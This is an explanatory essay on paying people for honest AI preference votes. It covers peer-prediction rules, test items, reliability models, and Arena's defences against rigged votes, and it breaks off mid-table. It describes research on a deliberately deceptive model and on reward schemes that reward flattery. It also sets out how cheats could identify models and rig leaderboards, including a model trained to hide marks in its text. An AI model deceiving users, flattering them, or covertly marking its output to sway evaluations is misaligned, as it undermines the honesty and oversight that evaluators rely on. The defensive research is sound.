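An organiser can avoid rewarding agreement and still lose the minority view later by recording only the majority's choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual practice when several people have judged the same pair of answers. It reports that, in three datasets rated by people, the more popular answer received an average of 63%, 74% and 84% of the votes, so the 70/30 split in the example is not unusual. Small groups make these averages hard to interpret, because four people choosing by coin toss would produce an average majority of 69%.

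Keeping all the votes solves part of the problem. A reward model trained on honest votes that split 70/30 learns a score difference of 0.85, which preserves the split. But training a language model with those scores favours the higher-scoring answer, so the finished model may rarely write anything like A, the minority's choice.

Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models instead of one. For any two answers, A and B, the share of reward models that prefer B should match the share of people who do. If 70% of people prefer B, a single model that always prefers B is off by 30 percentage points, while three models, two of which prefer B, are off by about 3. A developer could train a separate version of the main model on each reward model, then offer users several answers or let them choose a version. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to match people's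 votes better than any single model that always picks one winner could.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) examines reward models that learn a spread as well as a score for each answer. The spread can help distinguish two answers that split opinion from two that everyone finds equally good, although both pairs may have similar scores.

Keeping disagreement has drawbacks too. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared ways of training models to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on vote shares matched people better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they marked more comments as contested than the raters had. For a safety filter, the loss would outweigh the gain if the unanimous comments included the worst abuse.

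Halpern and colleagues say that people may share an intuition about goals such as safety, and that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than a range of opinions. The HateXplain results suggest that people don't share an intuition on every safety question. A settled ban on revealing home addresses calls for one answer, but there may be no single answer to where offensive speech becomes hateful.

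Some divided votes come from people with different needs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a software engineer and a student learning to program want different explanations of the same code. Averaging their votes could produce an explanation that suits neither, while a model told who was asking could satisfy both. On political or moral questions, personalised answers risk letting each user hear only their own views, a concern Halpern and colleagues raise.

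Personalisation also requires records of who voted for what. Halpern and colleagues note that if every question splits 70/30, the shares alone can't show whether the same people are in the minority each time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore urges developers to release each person's judgements along with the totals. The 2024 dataset *PRISM* was built to study differences between people's judgements, and Chua and colleagues cite it, with its 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences depend on the person and the context.

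All of these methods need honest votes. If a game has rewarded the 30 players who prefer A for voting for B, detailed records don't help, because every player's record shows a vote for B.

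## Peer prediction: paying for honest comparisons when no answer is known

Peer prediction also scores players against each other, but it rewards only agreement beyond what would have happened anyway. When scores depended on plain agreement, the reviewer who spotted an adult dose in advice about a child did better to mark the answer "fine", because she thought there was a 30% chance that her partner had noticed the error too.

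Suppose that reviewers mark only 5% of all answers as "flawed". The organiser now gives her a bonus if her verdict matches her partner's on the same answer, and deducts the same amount if it matches someone's verdict on another answer, picked at random. Write "flawed" as +1 and "fine" as −1. If x is her verdict, y her partner's verdict on the same answer and z the verdict on the other answer, she earns

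xy − xz.

She gets 2 points if she matches only y, −2 if she matches only z, and 0 otherwise. If she marks "flawed", she matches y 30% of the time and z 5% of the time, so she earns 2 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.5 points on average. If she marks "fine", she matches y 70% of the time and z 95% of the time, so she loses 0.5 points on average. Reporting the error honestly therefore earns her more points, even though her partner probably missed it.

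Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed this bonus-penalty rule in 2013. It also pays nothing for lazy consensus, because if everyone marks everything "fine", an equal deduction cancels each bonus.

Even under this rule, a reviewer who spots a very subtle error does better not to flag it if partners would flag it less often than they flag answers in general. The rewards can also be small. If honest reviewers each flag 5% of answers, and a partner confirms 30% of those flags, they earn an average of only 0.05 points per answer, because correctly marking an answer "fine" earns almost nothing.

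### Comparing two answers with the help of a third

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule assumes that the questions are similar but independent of one another. Comparisons are related, since someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this connection to adapt the rule to preference data.

Suppose a player compares answers A and B. The organiser takes a third answer, C, to the same prompt and finds one peer who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. If the player honestly prefers A, this suggests that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. The organiser records each vote on the pairs A–B, C–B and C–A as +1 if it goes to the first answer in the pair and −1 otherwise. The formula is the same as before, with the C–B vote as y and the C–A vote as z.

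| Choice between C and B | Choice between C and A | Points for voting A | Points for voting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | +2 | −2 |
| C | C | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | C | −2 | +2 |

A player loses points only when the three votes form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. She gains points only when the votes rank C between A and B.

Suppose a player who prefers A expects a 60% chance that the first peer picks C over B, and a 40% chance that the second picks C over A. Voting for A gains her 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 points on average, and voting for B loses her 0.4. Neither she nor the organiser has to estimate these chances. Voting honestly gives her the higher average score as long as the first chance is higher than the second.

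Chen and her co-authors' proof that it is higher needs two assumptions. The first is that the players are alike and have no reason, before reading, to expect A to be better than B. The second is strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people would pick A over B, and most would pick B over C, then the majority for A over C must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley–Terry formula always satisfies this condition; under it, majorities of 60% and 70% imply a majority of 78% for A over C.

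Under a weaker kind of consistency, honest players can lose points. Chen and colleagues give an example with three ranked items, in which people pick the better of two neighbouring items 90% of the time but pick the best over the worst only 60%. The majority always favours the better item, yet an honest player would lose about 0.2 points on average and a liar would gain as much. Comparisons of AI answers might follow this pattern if people can easily rank two versions of the same explanation but struggle to compare an explanation with a diagram.

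When the assumptions hold, the mechanism is "symmetrically strongly truthful", meaning that honest voting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy pays more. The only one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reverses their true preference. If everyone votes at random or always gives the same response, the average payment is zero. Paying players simply for agreeing does not provide this protection. The guarantee does not cover equilibria in which players use different strategies, although Chen and colleagues think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

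Each player has to judge only one pair, but the organiser has to collect comparisons in triangles, which can require up to six times as many comparisons as the developer would otherwise need.

Chen and colleagues tested the payments on two existing datasets. In one, people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The researchers picked 249 women of similar age and regional background who had spent more than five minutes on the task, to stay close to the assumption that players are alike. Over 75% of them would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if they had answered at random.

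The other dataset came from the music site Last.fm and was used to test a version of the rule for social networks. Each of 1,892 users gained points for matching a friend on whether they listened to a given artist, and lost points for matching someone who was not a friend. For Lady Gaga, the real answers earned an average of 0.37 points and random answers almost nothing.

The tests show that real opinions are related in roughly the way the theory requires, and that a person who answers at random would do worse under the rule. But nobody in either dataset was paid by the rule, so the tests don't show how people would vote if they were trying to earn points.

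### Unusual tastes and shared shortcuts

The rule gives little incentive for honesty to a player who knows that her taste is unusual. Suppose she prefers A but knows that most people prefer B. She might expect peers to choose C over B only 40% of the time and C over A 60%. An honest vote would lose her 0.4 points on average, and a vote for B would gain her 0.4. She has the same reason to hide her preference as in a game that rewards plain agreement.

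Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and consider their assumption reasonable for judging the quality of AI answers, where they expect wide agreement, but not for polarised subjects such as politics. Their example is a buyer who wants the newest phone technology but whose payment depends on the answers of two people who care about price and ease of use. An organiser could choose peers who share a player's tastes, much as the Last.fm version uses friends, but would first need to know who those peers are.

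The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, is better for players with minority views. Each player gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of players will choose A, but 30% do. A vote for A then earns log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41 points, while a vote for B loses about 0.13, even though 70% of players chose B. Players also earn points for accurate predictions. In theory, honesty is the best strategy because a player's own taste is evidence about other people's, so she should expect her answer to be more common than others predict.

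That argument assumes that players start from the same beliefs and differ only because of what each has observed or felt. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that researchers could check this assumption using players' predictions, but found no study that reported doing so. Public datasets suggest that people often start from very different beliefs. The original version also needs many players per question, but developers often have only a few people judge each pair of answers.

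A shared shortcut can defeat the comparison rule too. Suppose all players vote for the longer answer. Length puts any three answers in a consistent order, so the votes never form a circle. If A is longer than B, there is a two-thirds chance that a randomly chosen C is also longer than B, but only a one-third chance that it is longer than A. Each player therefore earns 2 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 0.67 points, compared with 0.4 for honest voting in the earlier example. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only strategies based on a player's own preference between the answers. Players can find the shortcut without talking to each other, since people already tend to favour long answers.

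### Prize thresholds and rankings

The guarantees so far concern average points, but a player who needs a certain score to win a prize cares about her chance of reaching it. Under the peer truth serum, a rule that awards more points for agreement on rare answers, lying can raise that chance even as it lowers her average. Suppose reviewers mark 10% of answers as "flawed", and a partner agrees with half of those marks. A match on "flawed" earns 10 points, and a match on "fine" about 1.1. An honest reviewer averages 1.44 points per answer and has a 5% chance of earning 10 points on any one of them. A reviewer who marks everything "flawed" averages only 1 point but has a 10% chance of earning 10. If the prize goes to anyone who scores 10 points on a single answer, marking it "flawed" regardless of its quality doubles her chance of winning.

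In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for scoring rules that avoid this problem. Under such a rule, when others are honest, honesty gives a player at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching or exceeding any given score. She then can't do better by being dishonest, whether she values each point equally, wants only to pass a threshold or dislikes risk.

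A lottery is the simplest way to meet this requirement. The organiser turns each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so a higher average score always means a better chance. But luck hides much of the difference between careful and careless players. Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by splitting a player's questions into groups, running a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

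For questions with two possible answers, they propose another method, called enforced agreement. The organiser decides in advance how many times each answer should appear in a player's set, such as ten times each in a set of 20. If a player answers "fine" 15 times, a program picks five of those answers at random and changes them to "flawed" before calculating her score, so she gains nothing by giving the popular answer too often. In simulations, this method usually distinguished levels of effort better than the other rules with the same guarantee. It may suit comparisons in which the organiser shuffles the two answers, because honest players should then choose each side about equally often. The guarantee does not hold for questions with more than two possible answers.

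The bonus-penalty rule already meets Zhang and colleagues' requirement when a player makes only one comparison. Lying swaps her chance of winning two points with her chance of losing two, and under the rule's assumptions an honest player is more likely to win them than lose them. On a leaderboard, though, a player can also rise by lowering others' scores. Her votes help decide her peers' scores, and neither guarantee covers a player who votes to hurt a rival.

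*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the stronger guarantee to players who rank several answers. For each pair of answers, a player gains a point if a peer ranked them in the same order and loses one if the peer ranked them in the opposite order. If she ranks three answers A, B, C and her peer ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so she earns one point.

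This is plain agreement applied to pairs. It works in theory because the model, like the one for single comparisons, assumes that players have no reason to favour any answer before reading. A player who finds A better than B should then think a peer is more likely to agree than disagree, whereas a reviewer who finds an error may expect most peers to miss it. The ranking model also allows some players to judge more accurately than others. A player who knew her taste was unusual could still earn more by giving a false ranking.

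Players could also agree to rank answers by their position on the screen. To prevent this, *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* recommends shuffling and rephrasing the answers separately for each player. Players could still rank by another visible feature, and the paper names such shortcuts as its main limitation. In peer review, for example, everyone might rank papers by the authors' institutions.

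In simulations with 25 players and 30 items, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given score, as the theory predicts. With the sushi data, this held for most scores but not all. As the researchers scrambled one person's sushi ranking step by step, her average payment fell, so the score reflected the quality of her ranking.

### How people respond to the payments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled online experiment on whether people paid by peer prediction tell the truth. Players on Mechanical Turk imagined themselves as children collecting sweets at one of two equally likely kinds of house. At one kind, 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears, and at the other, 70% were M&M's. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown whether it was an M&M or a gummy bear. The clown could not check, so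 he paid players according to how their claims compared.

Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims. The researchers tried four payment rules, each of which made honesty an equilibrium. Players received their average payment per round as a bonus.

| Payment rule | Average if all are honest | Payment if all make the same claim | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
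|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | About 5% or fewer |
| Both kinds of match pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Anyone can gain by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% | None |
| Unanimous claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

When empty agreement paid well, many groups settled on it without communicating. Some players under the second rule later said they had chosen gummy bears because these were slightly more common. When the researchers made empty agreement unattractive, players mostly stopped using it but did not become honest. In the third version, more than half of the players played almost at random.

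Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth throughout, although they had no financial reason to.

The people with flat pay also had no partners whose claims they could follow, so the contrast may not be due to pay alone. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that telling the truth took almost no effort in this game, and that nobody had told the players that honesty was an equilibrium. Gao and colleagues also kept the same players together, which gave them time to coordinate, and did not test the bonus-penalty rule. Like their last version, that rule makes unanimous claims unprofitable, so the result suggests that removing the reward for collusion may not be enough to make people honest.

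Later experiments have been more encouraging, especially where a good answer takes work. Lehmann's review describes one by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which players tried to identify which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one. To draw a marble as a clue, they had to complete an extra unpaid task. Some players were paid a flat fee, some bet on the right answer, and some bet on their peers' choices. Those who bet on their peers did more of the extra tasks than those with a flat fee, but fewer than those who bet on the right answer. More effort led to more accurate answers. The researchers explained the payments in full and didn't hint that honesty was the best strategy.

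In *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) tested their rule in a real class where students graded each other. According to Lehmann, the rule improved the grades slightly but measurably, though it isn't clear whether the students understood it.

In India, people had a stronger motive to lie. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) used people's reports about small-business owners in their community to predict who would benefit most from a cash grant. The average owner earned a monthly return of 9.4% on extra capital, while those the community ranked in the top third earned an estimated 24% to 30%. People distorted their reports when these could affect who got money, but simple payment mechanisms restored the incentive to be truthful. A related working paper, *Paying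 for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), found that, by respondents' own estimates, honest answers maximised their expected payments under a version of the Bayesian truth serum.

A voter who supplies preference data can face a similar conflict if they have a stake in one of the models. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings) gives conditions under which payments can still produce honest reports when players care about the overall result.

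### Telling players that honesty pays

Few players will work out why a peer-prediction rule rewards honesty. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules of this general kind and concluded that the evidence for them was "limited and generally weak", mainly because most are too complex to explain to participants. Researchers therefore often tell participants only that they will earn the most by being truthful.

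The message about honesty has an effect by itself. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77% on average, while people who actually had to donate gave 44%. A group that was asked the hypothetical question and given the message said 47%. The message worked less well in a study by Barrage and Lee, in which 81% voted for a hypothetical donation, 66% did so after reading the message, and 40% did so when the money was real.

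Most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum used such a message, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the payments. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, players read no message but saw their scores after each question. Over time, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names, which suggests that people can learn from the payments alone.

Telling participants that honesty earns the most may be enough for a single survey, but it is riskier in a game with regular players. The claim is true only if other players are honest and the rule's assumptions hold, and in at least one study that Lehmann cites, honest players did not earn the most. Regular players have many chances to notice when the claim is false, and may then distrust other instructions too.

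For a quick vote between two short answers, *Trick or Treat* favours a flat fee, because answering honestly takes little effort and a complicated reward can lead players to look for ways to game it. Peer prediction is easier to justify when players must read two long answers or check a calculation, because a flat fee pays them the same if they skip the work. The marble experiment suggests that even then, an organiser who can verify some of the answers would do better to reward accuracy directly.

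### Payments for people and rewards for models

No AI laboratory, voting platform or game is publicly known to use peer prediction to pay people for preference data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses such payments for human feedback, but only in theory. Researchers have begun to use the same rules to train AI models, where nobody has to explain the scoring to participants.

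Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps another model, the "expert", predict what a third model will answer. They used these scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, a small model asked to judge honesty directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

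Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They prove that honesty remains close to an equilibrium without it if there are enough models and experts, all drawn from the same varied population.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the Bayesian truth serum to models that tend to agree with the user, and its calculations show that the guarantee that honesty scores best holds only on average. Suppose 50% of answers are expected to side with the user, but on one question 90% do. Always agreeing with the user then earns 0.59 points on that question, compared with 0.37 for honesty. On a question where only 10% side with the user, always agreeing loses 1.61 points, while honesty still earns 0.37. Honesty scores higher on average if both kinds of question are equally common, but a training set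 in which the user is usually right could reward the flattery the method is meant to remove.

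## Catching cheats: random pairing, test items, repetition and automated players

Peer prediction tries to reward honest answers more than dishonest ones. The image-labelling games relied more on simpler controls, which make cheating harder or limit the damage it does. Von Ahn and Dabbish recommended random pairing, test items and repetition for any game with a purpose. These controls suit image labelling, but each depends on conditions that often don't hold when people compare AI answers.

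### Random pairing

In the ESP Game, random pairing keeps two friends who have agreed to type "a" for every image from choosing each other as partners. It works better when more people are online. If ten players share this agreement, each has a 0.9% chance of being paired with another of the ten when 1,000 players are online, and a 47% chance when only 20 are. When too few people are online, a game can pair someone with the recorded moves of an earlier player. That stops friends from playing together live, but it doesn't help if the recording came from a cheat who also typed "a" for every image.

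Random pairing also relies on each person having only one account. Someone who runs 100 of the 1,000 accounts online would be paired with herself in about 10% of her games. Random pairing protects only against codes that players agree on privately. If someone posts on a popular forum that players should type "a", any two players who read the post can match without having met.

People who attack models or compare answers usually work alone, so the organiser cannot pair them at random but can still randomise what each player sees. Voting platforms rely on picking the models at random and hiding their names, so a voter who wants to help one company's model can do little. This control fails if voters can work out which model wrote which answer.

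### Test items

Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested distrusting everything from a player who gets a test item wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers and a player faces ten test items. Someone who always guesses has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all ten right. Someone who guesses on half the questions and answers the others correctly has a 6% chance, and someone who guesses on one question in ten has a 60% chance. Test items are therefore much better at catching players who always guess than players who guess only sometimes.

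Some preference questions have known answers because one of the two AI responses gets a date wrong, reveals a private address that the rules protect, or runs to ten sentences when the user asked for three. These questions can test whether a player reads carefully and knows the rules, but not whether she reports her tastes honestly. She could reject the response with the wrong date and then choose between two poems at random. Attackers in red-teaming don't answer questions, so test items can check only the people who judge the attacks.

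An organiser might use an expert's preferences as the known answers, but this is risky because experts disagree. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that described Arena's voting system, Berkeley graduate students compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts online. Two of these experts agreed on 90% of comparisons for one pair of models and 79% for another. If one expert's choices served as ten test items, the other would get all ten right only 34% of the time for the first pair of models and 10% for the second. The organiser would have to allow some wrong answers, or use only pairs of answers on which experts agree. Those are probably the easiest pairs, and players may notice the difference.

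Regular players can also learn to recognise test items. Suppose the organiser has 100 of them and inserts one at random into every ten tasks. After 1,000 tasks, a player has seen about 63 of the 100, and players who share what they have seen will learn them sooner. Anyone who recognises the test items can answer those with care, guess on everything else and keep a perfect record on the tests. The organiser therefore needs a steady supply of new ones. At four minutes each, 100 new items would take one expert almost seven hours.

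### Repetition and shared mistakes

Von Ahn and Dabbish reasoned that if n pairs have entered the same answer, and each pair is right at least half the time, the answer is right with a probability of at least

1 − (1/2)^n.

For five pairs this is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%, on the reasoning that the answer can be wrong only if all five pairs went wrong.

The argument works better for labels than for votes. Pairs who mislabel a picture will rarely choose the same wrong word, so five matches on one word are strong evidence. When a question has only two possible answers, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so a unanimous vote supports the chosen answer only if players do better than chance. Five players who toss coins may all choose A whether or not A is better. If each player is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous vote of five is right 98.6% of the time,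 provided that either answer was equally likely to be the better one.

With labels as with votes, repetition removes only independent errors. Suppose that on a fraction c of questions all players make the same mistake, and that on the others the chance of error is (1/2)^n. The overall chance of error is then

c + (1 − c)(1/2)^n,

which is never less than c, however large n is.

| Number of pairs | Error if no mistakes are shared | Error if players share a mistake on 10% of questions |
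|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

Collecting more votes doesn't correct a bias that players share, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. Suppose an organiser wants to know which answer is more accurate, but in 10% of comparisons the less accurate one is so much more flattering that everyone prefers it. Extra votes on those comparisons only make the organiser surer of the wrong result. The organiser can't detect the error from the votes alone, because everyone might also agree on an accurate answer. The same votes would be correct if the organiser only wanted to know which answer people like.

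Arena's voters agreed with the Berkeley experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons. The experts agreed with each other more often, and *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the public's votes against the much weaker Llama-2-13B, compared with 89% and 87% of the two experts' choices. More votes from the same public would not close that gap. Voters need not share a bias to produce it. Random mistakes also pull a strong model's win rate towards 50%, because they turn more of its wins into losses than the reverse. Unlike random mistakes, a shared bias can put the worse model ahead.

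A company can exploit voters' shared tastes even when every vote is honest. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2025) that a version of Llama 4 Maverick entered by Meta was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Checks on individual voters would not have revealed this problem. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added Meta's public version and changed its policy.

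Arena tries to correct some shared biases when it calculates the rankings. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it extends the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how much style features such as length sway voters, and separates that effect from each model's score. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two further corrections from May 2026, for votes that Arena collects by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Those voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

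Such corrections work only for biases the organiser has thought of and can measure. A program can count words or record which side an answer appeared on, but flattery is harder to measure. A correction for length may also penalise answers that are longer because they explain more.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

If players differ in how careful they are, an organiser can do better than count every vote equally. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the right answers and each player's reliability together:

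1. Start with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote on each question.
2. Compare each player's votes with those answers, and estimate how often she gives each response when a particular answer is right.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to reliable players.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose the method estimates that one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first marks an AI answer as "flawed" and the others mark it as "fine". Her vote multiplies the odds that it is flawed by 9, and each of theirs divides the odds by 1.5. If the odds were even before the votes, they are now 4 to 1, so there is an 80% chance that the answer is flawed, even though two of the three reviewers marked it as fine.

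The method can identify careful players because they tend to agree with one another, while careless players make different mistakes. If most players share a bias, such as favoring flattering answers, the method treats their biased votes as correct and gives a low score to a player who doesn't choose the flattering answer.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of AI answers. They could choose either answer or a tie. Their average reliability was 0.65, compared with 0.33 for random choices. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had judged very few pairs, so they reflected limited data more than carelessness. An organiser who dismissed these people would often be penalising them for being new.

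Huang and colleagues also gave less weight in training to comparisons that reliable players disagreed on. The full method raised one model's win rate on a set of hard questions from 43.7% to 46.6%, but without the reliability estimates the win rate was only 42.5%. Results for other models and training methods varied, and a few got slightly worse.

To use the method on preferences, Huang and colleagues had to assume that each comparison has a hidden true answer. They describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but it affects which data are kept. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple averaging, and the researchers left ties out of the training data. This can exclude questions on which people's tastes differ as well as questions that people answered carelessly.

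### Blind voting on Arena

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Arena keeps its votes blind. A visitor types any prompt, and two models chosen by the platform answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes from people who know the names when they vote don't count towards the ranking, and Arena filters out conversations that contain a model or company name.

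*Chatbot Arena* also describes a test for unusual voters. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If a model has won only 10% of its past meetings with another, a vote for it gets a value of p = 0.1. One such vote is weak evidence, since 10% of earlier votes on that pair went the same way. The test therefore adds up −2 ln p over all of a voter's choices. Ten such votes in a row total 46, above the limit of 35 for ten votes at the stricter of the paper's two settings. The test checks each voter at five randomly chosen points in their first 100 votes, so that cheats can't predict when they will be checked.

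In a small trial, the researchers ran the test on 25 ordinary voters and 25 they had picked for odd behaviour, such as typing "hi" 100 times. At the stricter setting, it caught 13 of the odd voters, who had made no effort to hide, and wrongly flagged one ordinary voter. The test also measures only how much a voter differs from the others, so it could flag an honest person with unusual tastes.

### Rigging the votes

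Blind voting protects the ranking only if voters can't recognise the models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that they can. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model family more than 90% of the time, but Arena already discarded votes that followed such answers. The researchers therefore chose ordinary prompts, collected 50 answers to each from 22 models and trained a simple program on the words each model used. On the best prompts, it recognised most models with over 95% accuracy.

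They then simulated a cheat who votes only when her favourite model appears, using a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. She needed 322 votes to move the fifth-placed model to fourth, and 3,127 to move it to first. But because the platform chooses the models, she would have to submit about 206,000 prompts to get those 3,127 chances to vote. If the platform had no defences, her main expense would be the program that recognises the model, at about $440.

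Companies have the most to gain from cheating, and they can recognise their own models even more easily, so blind voting is weakest against them. They could store every answer a model writes and look for a match, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cheat can also use comparisons in which their favourite model doesn't appear. The Bradley–Terry formula calculates all scores together, so a vote between two models can change a third model's score. For example, if the favourite has often beaten model X, a vote for X makes those past wins count for more and raises the favourite's score. In an idealised simulation in which the cheat knew every model's name, 20,000 votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places on average, while voting only when the favourite appeared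 raised it by about four. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where a program had to recognise them, the gain was three to five places.

Both teams worked on copies of the leaderboard and warned Arena in 2024. In January 2025, Arena knew of no real attempt to rig the votes. The two studies examined several defences:

| Defence | How it hinders a cheat | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Login, with a limit on votes per account | She needs many accounts | She can hire people, and honest voters may behave differently once they are identifiable |
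| A puzzle to prove that each voter is human | Every vote costs more | Cheap services solve such puzzles |
| Counting each prompt only once | She must learn to recognise models from new prompts | Some programs recognise models from prompts they were not trained on |
| Comparing voters with past results | One-sided or random votes stand out | She can copy the public ranking when her favourite isn't involved |
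| Publishing slightly altered scores | Anyone who copies the ranking gives herself away | Honest readers see a less accurate ranking |
| Discarding surprising votes | Votes for a likely loser don't count | Honest surprises disappear too |

Refusing repeated prompts would force a cheat to prepare the program for each new one, at about $2.20 a prompt. That comes to around $450,000 for the 206,000 prompts in the earlier example, or closer to $7,000 if a prompt counted as used only after a vote. A cheat could avoid most of this expense with a program like the one Min and colleagues trained, which could also recognise models from their answers to unfamiliar prompts.

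Min and colleagues also showed how easily cheats can imitate honest voters. When cheats cast about 20% of their votes normally, the share caught by the test for unusual voters fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain. Discarding every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning still left cheats with gains of six places or more. It would also remove every honest vote for the weaker model in such pairs, so that model would seem to lose every time.

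*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if 10% of votes are of poor quality, models can move by up to five places in a ranking, whether the voters are malicious or just don't care. *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* (The Decoder) reports that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings is enough to change the top model on most platforms, because the leading models have very similar scores. A reward model trained on the same votes is probably less sensitive to a few hundred bad ones, since it doesn't have to produce a single winner, but it would still be affected if a tenth of the data were bad.

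Arena has since added safeguards. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it began applying its filters for poor data and for revealed names more consistently. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on a video. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation, though not whether each vote was honest. In its FAQ, Arena still invites people to vote as often as they like, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit per account.

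### Players who let an AI answer

Some players now ask an AI model for the answer and pass it off as their own. This doesn't necessarily matter in red-teaming, because an attack that works is useful whether a person or a model wrote it. But it defeats the purpose of collecting preference data, because the organiser is paying for a person's judgement and could have bought the model's for far less.

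*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study which estimated that as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI to summarise texts. That figure is old and comes from a writing task, where AI saves more effort than in choosing between two answers, so it is weak evidence of how many voters copy an AI's preferences today.

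Copied answers get past all the older controls. Two strangers who consult the same AI model will often agree, much as two copies of the image-blind program would have matched in the ESP Game. The model can spot many factual errors, so players who copy its answers pass test items. Repetition counts the model's mistakes repeatedly, and a reliability model may rate the copiers as the most careful players because they agree so often. Software that detects AI writing doesn't help when players only click on A or B.

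Zhang and colleagues' solution is to ask an AI model the same questions and look for agreement between people that its answers can't explain. They group the questions by the model's answer and apply the bonus-penalty rule within each group, where each match adds or subtracts one point.

Suppose that, on questions where the model prefers A, honest players prefer B 30% of the time, and that when one honest player prefers B, another does so 60% of the time. Two honest players' answers then match 76% of the time on the same question and 58% of the time on different questions. An honest player averages the difference, 0.18 points. A player who copies the model always answers A, which matches an honest player's answer 70% of the time whether the questions are the same or different. She therefore averages zero, as does someone who guesses.

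Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the MultiPref data by replacing some of the players with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original player scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A value of 0.5 means the method did no better than guessing.

| How the organiser scores players | Average over simulated crowds | Level that 10% of crowds fell below |
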